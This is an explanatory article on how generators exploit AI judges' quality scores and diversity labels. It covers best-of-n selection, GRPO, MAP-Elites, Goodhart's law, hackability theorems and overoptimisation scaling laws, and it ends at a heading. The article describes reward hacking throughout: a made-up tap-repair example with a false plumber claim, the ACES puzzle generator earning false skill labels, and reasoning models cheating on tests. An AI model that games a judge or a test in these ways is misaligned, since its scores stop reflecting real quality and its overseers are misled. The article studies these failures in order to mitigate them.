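# Exploitation of AI feedback on quality and diversity, and how it is mitigated

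## What AI feedback is and how systems optimise it

AI feedback is a score, label, comparison or critique that an AI model gives of an output. Developers use it to select outputs or to train the system that produces them. The model that gives the feedback is the judge. It is usually a large language model, the kind of text-predicting program behind chatbots, with written instructions to grade, compare or label outputs. The system that produces the outputs is the generator. It can be another language model, a search process, or the same model as the judge with different instructions. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, researchers call the generator the policy.

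AI judges now do much of the grading that people used to do. Their judgements can determine which answer a user sees, which texts enter a training set and which behaviours a model learns. But an output can score highly without being good, and some researchers argue that this is true of every form of AI feedback.

Suppose a hardware chain wants short instructions for fixing a dripping tap. One language model writes drafts, and a second model, the judge, grades them. The true objective is that customers who follow the instructions stop the drip. Testing every draft on real taps is impractical, so the chain relies on the judge's score. This score is the proxy reward, the signal the system maximises in the hope that doing so also achieves the true objective.

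### How a language model acts as a judge

The chain could ask the judge whether a beginner could fix the tap from these instructions, and request a one-word answer, yes or no. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and software can read those probabilities. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023), which describes a search method for stories and poems, derives its quality score from the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers. If the judge gives "yes" a probability of 90% and "no" 10%, the logarithm of the ratio is about 2.2. At 60% and 40%, it is about 0.4. Two drafts that would both get a plain "yes" therefore receive different scores, and the search can use that difference to choose which one to keep.

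Asking for a rating from 1 to 10 is simpler. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used such ratings, rescaled to 0–1, as one of the rewards they compared in *Rubrics as Rewards* when training a model on medical and scientific questions. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) warned in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that ratings may miss small differences between two answers and are likely to change more than comparisons do when the judge is a different model.

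In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two drafts and picks the better one or declares a tie. The number of comparisons grows quickly, since ten drafts make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. The order of the drafts can also affect the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of deliberately similar answers and then swapped their positions, it gave a consistent verdict only about 65% of the time, and the other judges they tried did worse. The usual fix is to repeat the comparison with the order changed. The Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), put each pair to its judge four times in random order, averaged the verdicts and discarded pairs that were too close. It then used the remaining pairs to train a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score, so that later training did not need comparisons.

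A judge can also assign drafts to categories, for example by whether they call for no tools, a spanner or a full toolkit. The category label doesn't indicate whether the draft works.

A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually with weights. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish between a single overall verdict, separate scores on several dimensions, and "atomic" criteria that the judge answers with yes or no. With yes-or-no criteria, the reward is the total weight of the criteria a draft meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Suppose the chain's rubric gives 1.0 to "tells the reader to shut off the water", 0.7 to "lists the parts to buy" and 0.3 to "keeps a friendly tone". A friendly draft that includes the water instruction but omits the parts scores 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream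 Utility* (2026) describes judging each criterion separately and then taking a weighted sum as the existing method for open-ended tasks. The judge can instead read the whole rubric and return one rating, which leaves the weighing to the model. Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results that way, though it makes it harder to tell where a score came from.

### Why developers use judges

People use AI feedback mainly because it is cheaper and faster than human feedback. Zheng and colleagues called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly", and found that GPT-4's preferences matched those of people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) still gives cost and speed as the advantages of an AI judge, but adds that agreement with people varies with the task and with how expert the people are. The 80%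 figure comes from general chat, so it would need checking before being applied to a specialised field such as plumbing.

The other reason is that many qualities are hard to define in code. A program can compare a final answer in mathematics with the known one, or run software against a set of tests, and *DeepSeek-R1* relied on such rules for its reasoning tasks. Such rules can't determine whether a story counts as horror or whether a beginner will understand a set of instructions.

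In an early and influential use of AI feedback, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human labels of harmfulness with a model's comparisons between answers, guided by a short list of written principles. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that training against rubrics has since extended AI feedback to creative writing, healthcare and scientific assistance.

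### Quality signals and diversity signals

Most of these scores are quality signals, which rank outputs from worse to better, and the system tries to increase whatever they measure. A diversity signal describes how an output relates to the others, either by naming its kind ("needs no tools") or by measuring how far it is from what the system already has. A design that needs a spanner is no better than one that needs no tools, but the chain wants some of each because its customers differ.

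A mistaken quality score makes one bad draft look good, while a mistaken label can make the whole collection look broader than it is, even if the draft it is attached to is good. For example, if the "no tools" draft calls for a spanner on line four, the customer without a spanner has no usable draft, but the chain's records show that customer as served. Checking each draft for quality alone would never reveal this.

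### Four ways of optimising a signal

Best-of-n is the most direct method. The generator writes n drafts for the same request, the judge scores them all, and the system returns the one with the highest score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) lists best-of-n and reinforcement learning as the typical ways to optimise a reward model's score. Best-of-n does not change the generator. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that the generator could already write everything best-of-n returns, though perhaps very rarely.

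Iterative rewriting uses the judge's written criticism as well as its scores. A model writes a draft, a judge (often the same model) criticises it, the model revises it, and the cycle repeats. Bai and colleagues used a randomly drawn principle in each round and trained a model on the final versions. A system can also rewrite the instructions it gives to the generator, and each accepted change then affects every later draft.

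Quality-diversity search aims for many good outputs that differ from each other. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, introduced the standard algorithm, MAP-Elites. The user picks a measure of quality and a few traits, and the traits divide the space of possible outputs into the cells of a grid, called the archive. Each cell keeps only the best output found so far with that combination of traits. Their running example is a search for the fastest robot at each combination of height and weight. For the hardware chain, one side of the grid could be the tools a repair needs and the other the type of tap. After some starting drafts have gone into their cells, the algorithm repeats four steps:

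1. Pick an existing draft from the archive at random.
2. Change it to make a new one.
3. Measure the new draft's quality and its traits.
4. Put it in the cell its traits point to if that cell is empty or holds a worse draft; otherwise discard it.

A new draft can thus fill an empty cell or replace a worse draft in an occupied one. For robots, height and weight are measured. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* uses a language model to make both judgements in step 3. This makes the method usable for text, but it also means that a wrong label can place a draft in an empty cell.

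Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. Many recent systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each request, the generator writes a group of answers, 64 in that work and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*, and a judge or a rule scores each one. GRPO subtracts the group's average from every score and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. Training then makes answers with a positive result more likely and answers with a negative result less likely, with limits on how far the generator can change at once. For example, if four answers score 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, the average is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so the results are about −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. The generator becomes more likely to write answers like the fourth, whether that answer scored well because its steps were clear or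 because of a quirk of the judge.

### When an error becomes exploitation

Exploitation, which most of the literature calls reward hacking, means raising the proxy reward in ways that don't improve the true objective or that make it worse. Suppose the chain's judge, which scores drafts on a ten-point scale, mistakenly adds two points to any draft that opens by claiming a licensed plumber has checked the instructions. The claim is false and doesn't help anyone fix a tap. Suppose also that one draft in a hundred happens to contain it.

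If the chain only wants to know how good its drafts are on average, the flaw hardly matters, because it affects about ten drafts in a thousand and raises the average by 0.02 of a point. Judges make many ordinary errors like this. Zheng and colleagues took answers containing a numbered list and put a reworded copy of the list in front of the original, adding no information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each rated the padded version better 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. These models date from 2023, so the exact rates are out of date, but the test shows that judges can make this error before any generator has learned to exploit it.

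If the chain uses best-of-n with 16 drafts per request, the chance that at least one contains the plumber sentence is about 15%. With 100 drafts, it is about 63%. If two points are enough to beat the honest drafts, the customer gets a false claim just as often. In that case, the fault rate would rise from 1% with one draft to about 63% with 100, even though the judge is no worse, because the selection step looks through more drafts and keeps the one with the top score.

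GRPO can go further because it trains the policy to follow the judge's preference. If the judge scores a group of 16 drafts identically except for an undeserved bonus to the one with the plumber sentence, the formula gives that draft a value of about 3.9 (the square root of 15). The value is the same whether the bonus is two points or a tenth of a point, since dividing by the spread of the scores scales small differences up. The sentence then appears in more groups, and training keeps reinforcing it. By the time every draft in a group contains the sentence, every customer is reading it, and training stops reinforcing it because the bonus cancels out.

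By the same arithmetic, some errors are harmless. If a judge scores every draft half a point too high, the ranking doesn't change, so best-of-n picks the same draft, and GRPO subtracts the extra half point. Wahi makes this point about any constant error and says that an error's effect depends on how it relates to the behaviour that optimisation favours.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found that the more candidates a system compares, the likelier it is that the scorer has overestimated the top-scoring one. Some overestimation is inevitable when scores contain random error. The winner may still be better than a candidate picked at random, and random error has no pattern for a generator to learn. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a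 target. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) credits earlier work on this law with separating benign drift, such as this random overestimation, from "optimization that seeks the gap". The second is exploitation in the full sense, and it can happen without any intent by the generator, because repeatedly keeping high-scoring outputs is enough to cause it.

Formal definitions of reward hacking differ slightly. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true objective hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true objective. This can be true even if no training run finds such policies. Wang and colleagues instead define hacking by what happens during a run. They model the judge's score as the true reward plus a bias term plus noise, and hacking occurs when the average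 bias term rises while the average true reward stays flat or falls. By their definition, the plumber sentence counts as hacking even if the instructions below it are no worse than before.

A rising score looks the same in both cases, and developers usually can't observe the true reward directly. They have to approximate it with a separate measurement, such as expert review or tests that other people wrote. The hardware chain could give drafts from before training to twenty customers and drafts from after training to another twenty. If twelve customers in each group mended their taps while the judge's average score rose from 6 to 9, the increase came from how the judge scores drafts rather than from drafts that helped more customers.

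## The argument that every AI-judged signal can be exploited

*Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2024) states that all AI feedback, whether it scores quality or assigns labels, is "susceptible to hacking", and that every method that optimises such feedback should "consider and mitigate" the problem. The paper describes ACES, a search system in which one language model writes programming puzzles and another labels the skills each puzzle requires. In early experiments, some puzzles were labelled with skills they did not require, so the researchers changed the system to reduce this.

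They gave no argument beyond their own experience, and the claim can mean at least three things:

- Existence: every judge scores some output above a better one, or gives some output a label it does not deserve.
- Strong optimisation: a search that pushes hard enough on the judge's signal will end up at such outputs.
- Practice: the systems people actually build, with ordinary budgets, end up there.

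Even if every AI judge can be exploited in principle, a search might never find the outputs that exploit it. The advice to mitigate exploitation depends mostly on whether searches find such outputs in practice.

### Whether every judge has exploitable outputs

A judge turns a whole text into one number or label, which discards most of the information in it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats this compression as a root of the problem because many different outputs end up with the same score, so a judge may rate an invented proof as highly as a valid one. Compression alone doesn't make a judge exploitable. Wahi points out that a single number can still put the outputs for a particular task in the right order. But a language-model judge accepts any text, including kinds its developers never tried. Earlier work cited in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*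 found inputs that fool all kinds of neural networks, so it is very likely that all of today's judges can be exploited too. This conclusion rests on experience, not on a proof about all possible judges.

Skalse and colleagues asked how closely a proxy must match the true objective to be impossible to exploit. In their example, a robot can clean three rooms that matter equally to the owner. If the reward covers only the attic and the bedroom, then whenever one cleaning plan scores higher than another, the owner either prefers it too or is indifferent. If the reward covers only the attic, cleaning only that room scores higher than cleaning the other two, which the owner would prefer. In this example, the reward can safely omit rooms only if the omitted rooms together matter no more than any single room it covers.

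Their main theorem concerns policies that choose actions with some probability. It applies to any set of these policies that leaves room to adjust all the probabilities slightly in any direction (a set that contains an open set). If a proxy and a true objective are unhackable on that set, then either one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank the policies in exactly the same order. The paper's abstract mentions only the first possibility.

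This is a very strict condition. Suppose a generator can write three drafts about the dripping tap: a clear guide worth 10 points, a rough one worth 6 and a useless one worth 0. The judge gives them 10, 4 and 0, so it ranks every draft correctly. If the generator switches from always writing the rough guide to writing the clear guide half the time and the useless one the other half, the judge's average score rises from 4 to 5, while the true average falls from 6 to 5. For single answers like these, a judge that isn't constant can avoid being exploited only if its score equals true quality times a positive number, plus or minus a fixed amount.

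The proof uses the fact that a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in which average reward rises. If the directions for the proxy and the true objective differ, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other, and this change is available because the set of policies is open. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes the same argument using slopes and derives the theorem as a special case of a broader theory.

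The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. A diversity reward depends on what the archive already holds, so the archive would have to count as part of the situation. Restricting attention to policies that already score close to the proxy's maximum doesn't help, because that set still contains an open set. A finite list of policies is different. For any true objective, Skalse and colleagues proved that such a list allows at least one proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the objective and still can't be hacked. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects a detail: the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line.)

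The theorem often doesn't apply to real systems. Best-of-n with at most 100 drafts from a fixed generator gives only 100 possible policies. A language model in training has far fewer adjustable weights than there are possible texts, so it can represent only a small fraction of all policies, and these contain no open set. Skalse and colleagues only partly characterised infinite sets of that kind.

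The theorem also does not measure harm. A tiny reversal counts as much as a disaster, and so does a policy with a low proxy score and a high true value, which optimisation would be unlikely to reach. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, and they write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from Laidlaw and co-authors, which applies only to proxies that correlate with the true objective. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse than the policy the designers started with. The tap judge is not hackable under this definition, because the policy it scores highest always writes the clear guide.

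### How selection favours a judge's mistakes

The model of a judge's score that Wang and colleagues use makes it easier to see what optimisation does. For a draft y:

score(y) = true quality(y) + bias(y) + noise

Bias is an error the judge repeats whenever the same feature appears, such as a bonus for long answers. Noise is error that changes from one judgement to the next. Choosing the draft with the highest score favours drafts that are high on quality, bias and noise. If these three terms are independent and normally distributed, each one's expected share of the winner's lead equals its share of the total variance, by a formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. For example, if the variances are 4 for quality, 1 for bias and 1 for noise, a winner that scores three points above average is expected to be two points better in quality, with half a point from bias and half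 a point from noise.

Averaging many judgments of each draft removes the noise but leaves the bias. A better generator can also make the problem worse if its drafts differ less in quality. If the variance of quality falls from 4 to 1, only one of the winner's three points reflects quality.

In this model, though, true quality keeps rising with the score, only more slowly. For quality to fall, the errors must be different, for instance rare and large, like the false plumber claim found in 1% of the tap drafts. If drafts with that claim get top marks and no honest draft scores as high, the highest-scoring of n drafts contains the claim with probability 1 − 0.99^n, which rises from 63% for 100 drafts to 99% for 500. With a rarer flaw, it takes more drafts to reach the same probability. The probability reaches 50% at about 69 drafts if the flaw occurs once in a hundred drafts, and at about 690,000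 if it occurs once in a million. Someone who checks the judge on 200 ordinary drafts would almost certainly miss the one-in-a-million flaw.

The calculation assumes that drafts with the flaw outscore all the others. If another 4% of drafts earn top marks without the flaw and the system breaks ties at random, the winner is flawed at most 20% of the time, however many drafts the generator writes. That is much lower than 99%, but still 20 times the original rate of 1%.

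Wahi worked through a case with five possible outputs in which choosing the judge's favourite from more drafts first helps and then hurts. The output the judge ranks first has a true value of only 0.1 and makes up 0.5% of what the generator writes. The one it ranks second is also overrated, with a true value of 0.4 and a frequency of 3.5%. The best output, worth 0.9, is ranked third. A random draft is worth 0.31 on average. By Wahi's formula, the judge's pick from eight drafts is worth 0.68 on average, the highest for any number of drafts. The average falls to 0.29 with 100 drafts, which is worse than choosing at random, and to about 0.12 with 500.

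Labels raise a similar problem even without scores. Suppose one draft in 10,000 belongs in a rare cell of an archive, and the judge wrongly assigns one draft in 1,000 to that cell. The judge is right about this cell for 99.9% of drafts, but ten of every eleven drafts it puts there don't belong.

Goodhart's law, which goes back to a 1975 paper by the economist Charles Goodhart on British monetary policy, loosely covers all these cases. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018) separated four mechanisms behind it. In the regressional form, selection picks up noise along with quality, as in the variance example. In the extremal form, a relationship that holds for ordinary outputs breaks down for unusual ones. For example, longer answers may be better up to a point, after which extra length adds nothing. The causal form arises when, say, informative answers tend to be long and a generator adds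 length without adding information. In the adversarial form, the system being judged actively manipulates the measure. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, caution that a symptom such as a rising score with falling quality is not enough to identify which mechanism produced it.

### What over-optimisation looks like when measured

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 paper by researchers at OpenAI, measured this rise and fall. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced them with a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and defined its score as true quality. They used its labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised GPT-3 models against these proxies using best-of-n or reinforcement learning. As optimisation went on, the score from the 6-billion-parameter model rose and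 then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which describes how far the probabilities of different outputs have moved from those of the original generator. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for 16 drafts and 3.6 for 100. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gain in true quality:

- best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)
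- reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

Here α measures how much optimisation helps at first, and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using data on up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

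Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model. The study measured quality by GPT-4's verdicts, which are themselves AI judgments. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in measured quality.

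Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. They filled a gap in the original by showing that the highest gain in true quality grows roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. This rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the comparisons contained no random errors. More data therefore helps slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only about 40%. They also proved, for a simplified model, that the KL divergence should grow only in line with log M. Optimising less than that misses potential gains, while optimising more risks exploiting the proxy.

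The decline is not inevitable. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) says that under best-of-n, true quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The paper's theorem allows at most one turning point, but some judges would produce more. Suppose the top-scoring 0.001% of drafts are good, the rest of the top 0.1% are bad, the rest of the top 10% are good, and all others are bad. The chance that the highest-scoring draft is good is then about 10% with one draft, 91% with 100, 10% with 10,000 and nearly 100% with a million. A developer who sees quality fall after 100 drafts therefore learns little about quality at a million.

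These experiments used scoring models trained on comparisons. A general language model given written grading instructions may make different errors, so α and β for one kind of judge may not apply to the other.

### Objections

One objection is that a search may never find the exploitable outputs that exist. This is true of limited searches. Wang and colleagues built biases into a judge in eight settings, and in two of them the model never exploited the bias during training. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments with hand-made proxy rewards, in which hacking occurred in five of nine settings. If one draft in a trillion exploits a flaw in the judge, a best-of-n system that samples a million drafts has about a one-in-a-million chance of drawing one.

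A standard language model assigns a nonzero probability to every possible text up to its length limit, unless its settings exclude some. As the number of samples grows without limit, best-of-n therefore converges on the text the judge scores highest, or on a mixture if several tie. The strong-optimisation claim holds for a given judge if that text is bad, but a judge with many flaws can still lead to a good result if the text is good. Nobody can check this directly, because there are far too many texts to score.

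Reinforcement learning can reach rare flaws sooner because it changes the generator's probabilities during training. If a draft with a weak version of the flaw gets a slightly higher score, training makes such drafts more common, and stronger versions then become more likely. But if only the complete flaw raises the score, training can't reinforce it until the generator happens to produce it once.

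Another objection is that developers can limit the optimisation, or use a generator too weak to reach the flaw. Skalse and colleagues recommend limits of this kind, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) supports them in theory. It proves that, under certain conditions, almost any objective that judges an agent by outcomes leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough, but that limiting its capabilities by the right amount produces valuable results. Finding the right amount is difficult because the judge's score keeps rising after quality has peaked, so developers need a separate measure of quality to know where to stop.

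A limit on KL divergence gives only a weak guarantee. Wahi shows that optimisation can increase the judge's average overrating by at most M√(KL/2), where M is the width of the range of the judge's errors. For the best of 16 drafts, this bound is 96% of M, and the average could never shift by more than M anyway. Stopping early also doesn't help if the flaw is common. In a second version of Wahi's example, the output that the judge scores highest is worthless and makes up half of what the generator writes, so quality falls from the first step.

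Evidence is mixed on whether a generator's size affects how it exploits a judge. The OpenAI study found that models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same KL divergence, suggesting that size matters little. But it tested only two sizes, and the researchers warned that their models were too weak for adversarial strategies. In the coding environment of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), reward hacking appeared only above a certain model size. A judge that seems safe with a small generator therefore needs testing again with a larger one.

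Another objection is that the claim is true but not specific to AI judges. Universities have turned away their best-qualified applicants to look more selective, and a boat in a racing game circled to collect bonus items instead of finishing the course. In one experiment with human raters, a robotic hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball without doing so. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, including cases with no AI judge in which systems exploited game rewards or broke out of constraints. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning in which a model's score rose without a matching gain in quality, concludes that any evaluator, human or automated, that relies on surface signals is vulnerable.

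Pourcel and colleagues made a similar concession. They measured a puzzle's difficulty by running a model's attempted solutions, which they considered harder to hack than a judge's opinion. But they noted that a puzzle that accepts any answer at random one time in 50 would look extremely difficult without testing any skill. They did not see this happen.

Theory supports this objection, since the theorem applies whoever or whatever supplies the reward. But sources of feedback differ in how much optimisation they have to withstand. A training run with 1,000 steps, 100 requests per step and 16 drafts per request needs 1.6 million judgements. At a minute each, these would take a person about 13 working years, whereas an AI judge can give them all within the run and will repeat the same bias every time. To use human ratings at this scale, developers usually train a reward model on a sample of them,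 so the generator still optimises against an AI judge. Code can be run as often as an AI judge, but people can read it and fix a specific fault. For some narrow tasks, such as checking a final number against a known answer, a coded test can also match the true objective exactly.

Case studies can test the practical claim directly if they measure quality separately from the judge's score. A single exploit proves the existence claim for the judge involved, but no number of cases can prove it for every judge. The strong-optimisation claim is harder to refute, because a system that shows no exploitation might show it under more optimisation. Researchers are more likely to write up a striking exploit than a run in which nothing went wrong, so published cases can't show how often exploitation occurs.

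## A puzzle generator that earned false skill labels

ACES, the puzzle-writing system introduced above, stands for Autotelic CodE Search, where "autotelic" describes a system that sets its own goals. Pourcel, Colas and colleagues (2024) wanted ACES to produce puzzles that were hard to solve and together required many different skills. They found exploitation in the labels for these skills.

A puzzle in ACES is a short test program that accepts or rejects a proposed answer. Solving it means writing a second program whose output passes the test. In one example from Pourcel and colleagues, the test starts with six heaps of objects and accepts any list of moves that wins the game of Nim against a computer opponent. The skills listed for this puzzle are array indexing, mathematical operations and game theory, but running the code can't show whether finding a winning list of moves takes any game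 theory.

### How ACES makes and files a puzzle

The 2024 system has a list of 20 skills and gives each puzzle between one and five of them. This makes 21,699 possible combinations, from 20 single skills up to 15,504 sets of five. Each combination is a cell in the archive. One round of the search goes as follows:

1. The system picks a target combination, such as recursion and string manipulation.
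2. It takes some difficult puzzles from cells with similar combinations to use as examples.
3. The generator receives the target and the examples, and writes a new puzzle.
4. Another language model, the solver, tries the puzzle 50 times. The system runs every attempt and discards the puzzle if none of them passes.
5. A language model writes a short description of the puzzle.
6. The labeller, a language model acting as a judge, reads the puzzle and the description and lists the skills required.
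7. The system files the puzzle under the labeller's combination, even if this differs from the target.

The difficulty score falls in a straight line as the solver's success rate rises. On a scale from 0 to 1, this amounts to:

difficulty = 1 − (successful attempts ÷ 50)

A puzzle that the solver gets right in 40 of 50 attempts scores 0.2, and one that it gets right in five scores 0.9. The highest possible score is 0.98, for a puzzle solved only once, because the system throws out puzzles that the solver never gets right.

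An earlier version of the system, described in *ACES* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023), had no difficulty score and only required the generator to supply a working solution. It sorted puzzles by any combination of ten broader skills, which gave 1,024 cells. Pourcel and colleagues wrote that producing a valid puzzle in a new cell mattered more than hitting the target, but a wrong label could also put a puzzle in a new cell.

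### How the false labels spread

In preliminary experiments for the 2024 version, the generator wrote simple puzzles with descriptions that listed skills the puzzles didn't need. Suppose the target skills are tree traversal and dynamic programming, and the generator writes a puzzle about reversing a word but lists both skills in its description. The puzzle is valid, so it passes the solving step. If the labeller then copies the two skills from the description, the system files the puzzle in a cell meant for much harder ones.

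The generator's weights stayed the same throughout, so it was not trained on the labeller's labels. Its instructions named the target skills, and a language model told to write a puzzle about tree traversal may well describe the result as one even if it isn't. At that point, the false description is an ordinary error in following instructions.

The labeling error led to exploitation because of how the system chose examples from its archive. False labels often put puzzles in cells with few or no others, and the system drew examples from those cells out of proportion to the number of puzzles in them. Later prompts therefore showed the generator simple puzzles paired with impressive lists of skills, and it wrote more like them.

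To illustrate this effect, suppose 90 puzzles share one common cell and ten mislabelled puzzles are each alone in a rare cell. If a system picks a cell at random and then a random puzzle within it, each mislabelled puzzle has a 1 in 11 chance of becoming the example, compared with 1 in 990 for each of the others. The mislabelled puzzles make up a tenth of the archive but supply about 91% of the examples.

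The 2023 system instead chose as examples the puzzles whose labels differed from the target on the fewest skills. This rule also favours puzzles with too many labels. Suppose every puzzle in an archive has one label, except for one that the labeller has wrongly credited with all ten skills. That puzzle is the closest match for any target with six or more skills, which covers 386 of the 1,024 targets, or 38%.

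In 2023, Pourcel and colleagues inspected puzzles labelled with all ten skills and found that they didn't truly combine all ten. These may have been simple labelling mistakes, but such a mistake can shape many later puzzles, whatever caused it.

### Two accounts of the exploit

Dharna and colleagues retold the story in August 2026 in their collection of surprising AI behaviour. Several details differ from the 2024 paper, and the first version of that paper explains one of the differences.

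| | 2023 version | 2024 version | Dharna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of skills | 10 | 20, with up to five per puzzle | 10 |
| Where the exploit appeared | Not described | Preliminary experiments | An experiment that started from only three puzzles |
| Where the false list of skills was | Not described | In the puzzle's description | In a comment at the top of the code |
| The fix | Not described | A description written without the target skills | A labeller that saw only the raw code |

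The ten skills in the later account match the 2023 system, so the account may describe an experiment with that system or a closely related one. The comparisons published in 2023 removed the target-setting or the skill labels, and none tested starting from three puzzles. Dharna and colleagues list the story as new to their collection, so they didn't take it from an existing publication. They also describe a more serious failure than the 2023 paper does, in which most of the archive's cells filled with irrelevant code.

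The comment at the top of the code is plausible too. The 2023 labeller received the whole puzzle and its solution, including any explanatory text in the code. The generator had seen the target skills when it wrote that text, so a false comment could have reached the labeller directly.

The two accounts agree that the labeller repeated skills from text whose author knew the target, but they disagree about the fix, which matters to anyone who wants to copy it. A labeller that sees only raw code can't repeat a false description, but it has to work out what the code does without help. The 2024 labeller still had a description, and the safeguard was in how the system produced it. The 2024 paper is the better authority on the system as published.

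### Descriptions written without the target

In the 2024 system, the model that writes the description is given the puzzle but not the target skills. If the code reverses a word, the model can't copy "tree traversal" from a list of targets. It can still misread the code, but there is no particular reason for its mistakes to favour the target. In the earlier formula for a judge's score, this removes one source of bias and leaves the noise.

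The generator can still pass on the target in other ways. It has access to the target when it writes the code, so it could name a function "traverse_tree" or leave a comment about trees. Unless the system removes such text, both the description writer and the labeller will read it.

Text inside the code can also be wrong by mistake. According to the comment in the Nim puzzle, the opponent plays optimally, but in the code it always cuts the largest heap to the size of the second largest, or removes one object if the two are equal. This is not optimal play, and a solver could win by simulating the opponent's replies without knowing any theory of the game. The comment therefore gives a labeller more reason to add "game theory" than the code does.

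A label can also name a skill that the puzzle doesn't require, even when the labeller reads the code correctly. One puzzle from 2023 is labelled "sorting and searching", and its test program does sort a list of numbers. But the test then returns the sorted list instead of checking anything, and Python counts any non-empty list as true. The answer [9, 5, 2, 8, 1] passes, and [1] would too, so the person solving the puzzle doesn't have to sort anything.

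Pourcel and colleagues noticed a milder form of this across all the methods they tried in 2023. The test programs increasingly did the computing, while the solutions only supplied some input. Their labelling instructions allowed for this by counting skills used "in the problem or solution". Hiding the target skills from the description writer wouldn't correct such a label, because the skill is in the code.

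### Difficulty measured by solving

The solver provides some protection here. Nearly all of its attempts at the list-sorting puzzle would pass, so the puzzle's measured difficulty would be close to zero, and the 2024 system is more likely to use difficult puzzles as examples. A model asked to rate the difficulty might call the puzzle moderately hard because it involves a sorting algorithm. A comment calling the puzzle "extremely challenging" could also raise that rating, but it can't make the solver's correct answers fail.

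This safeguard applies to quality and doesn't verify the labels. If the labeller files a hard string puzzle under "graphs", the puzzle keeps its high difficulty score, and the system may then use it as an example of a graph puzzle.

The score still allows the random-test loophole mentioned earlier, though the researchers did not observe it. If a test accepts one answer in 50 at random, at least one of the solver's 50 attempts has a 64% chance of passing. When that happens, the difficulty score averages about 0.97, close to the maximum. If the test accepts one answer in ten, the puzzle almost always passes the filter and scores about 0.9. Running each successful answer a second time would catch most of these puzzles, because a correct answer to a normal puzzle passes every time.

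A puzzle might also look hard only because of a weakness in the solver, which in the 2024 system was Llama-3-70B. Pourcel and colleagues compared the finished puzzles with existing Python benchmarks across 11 code-writing models, and the ACES puzzles were three times as challenging on average. Most of the difficulty is therefore unlikely to have come from one model's weaknesses. The comparison is weaker evidence about whether random tests made the puzzles hard, since all 11 models would fail such tests equally.

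Solvers can introduce errors in the other direction. *Reasoning to Cheat* (Pourcel, 2026) used ACES to study about 80 open-weight models on hard Python problems. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, cheated far more often than the others. If a solver passes a test through a loophole, the puzzle looks easier than it is. A single cheating attempt could even let a puzzle that is impossible to solve honestly through the filter. Someone who replaces Llama-3-70B with a newer reasoning model would therefore have to check how it passes the tests, as well as how often.

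### How accurate the labels were

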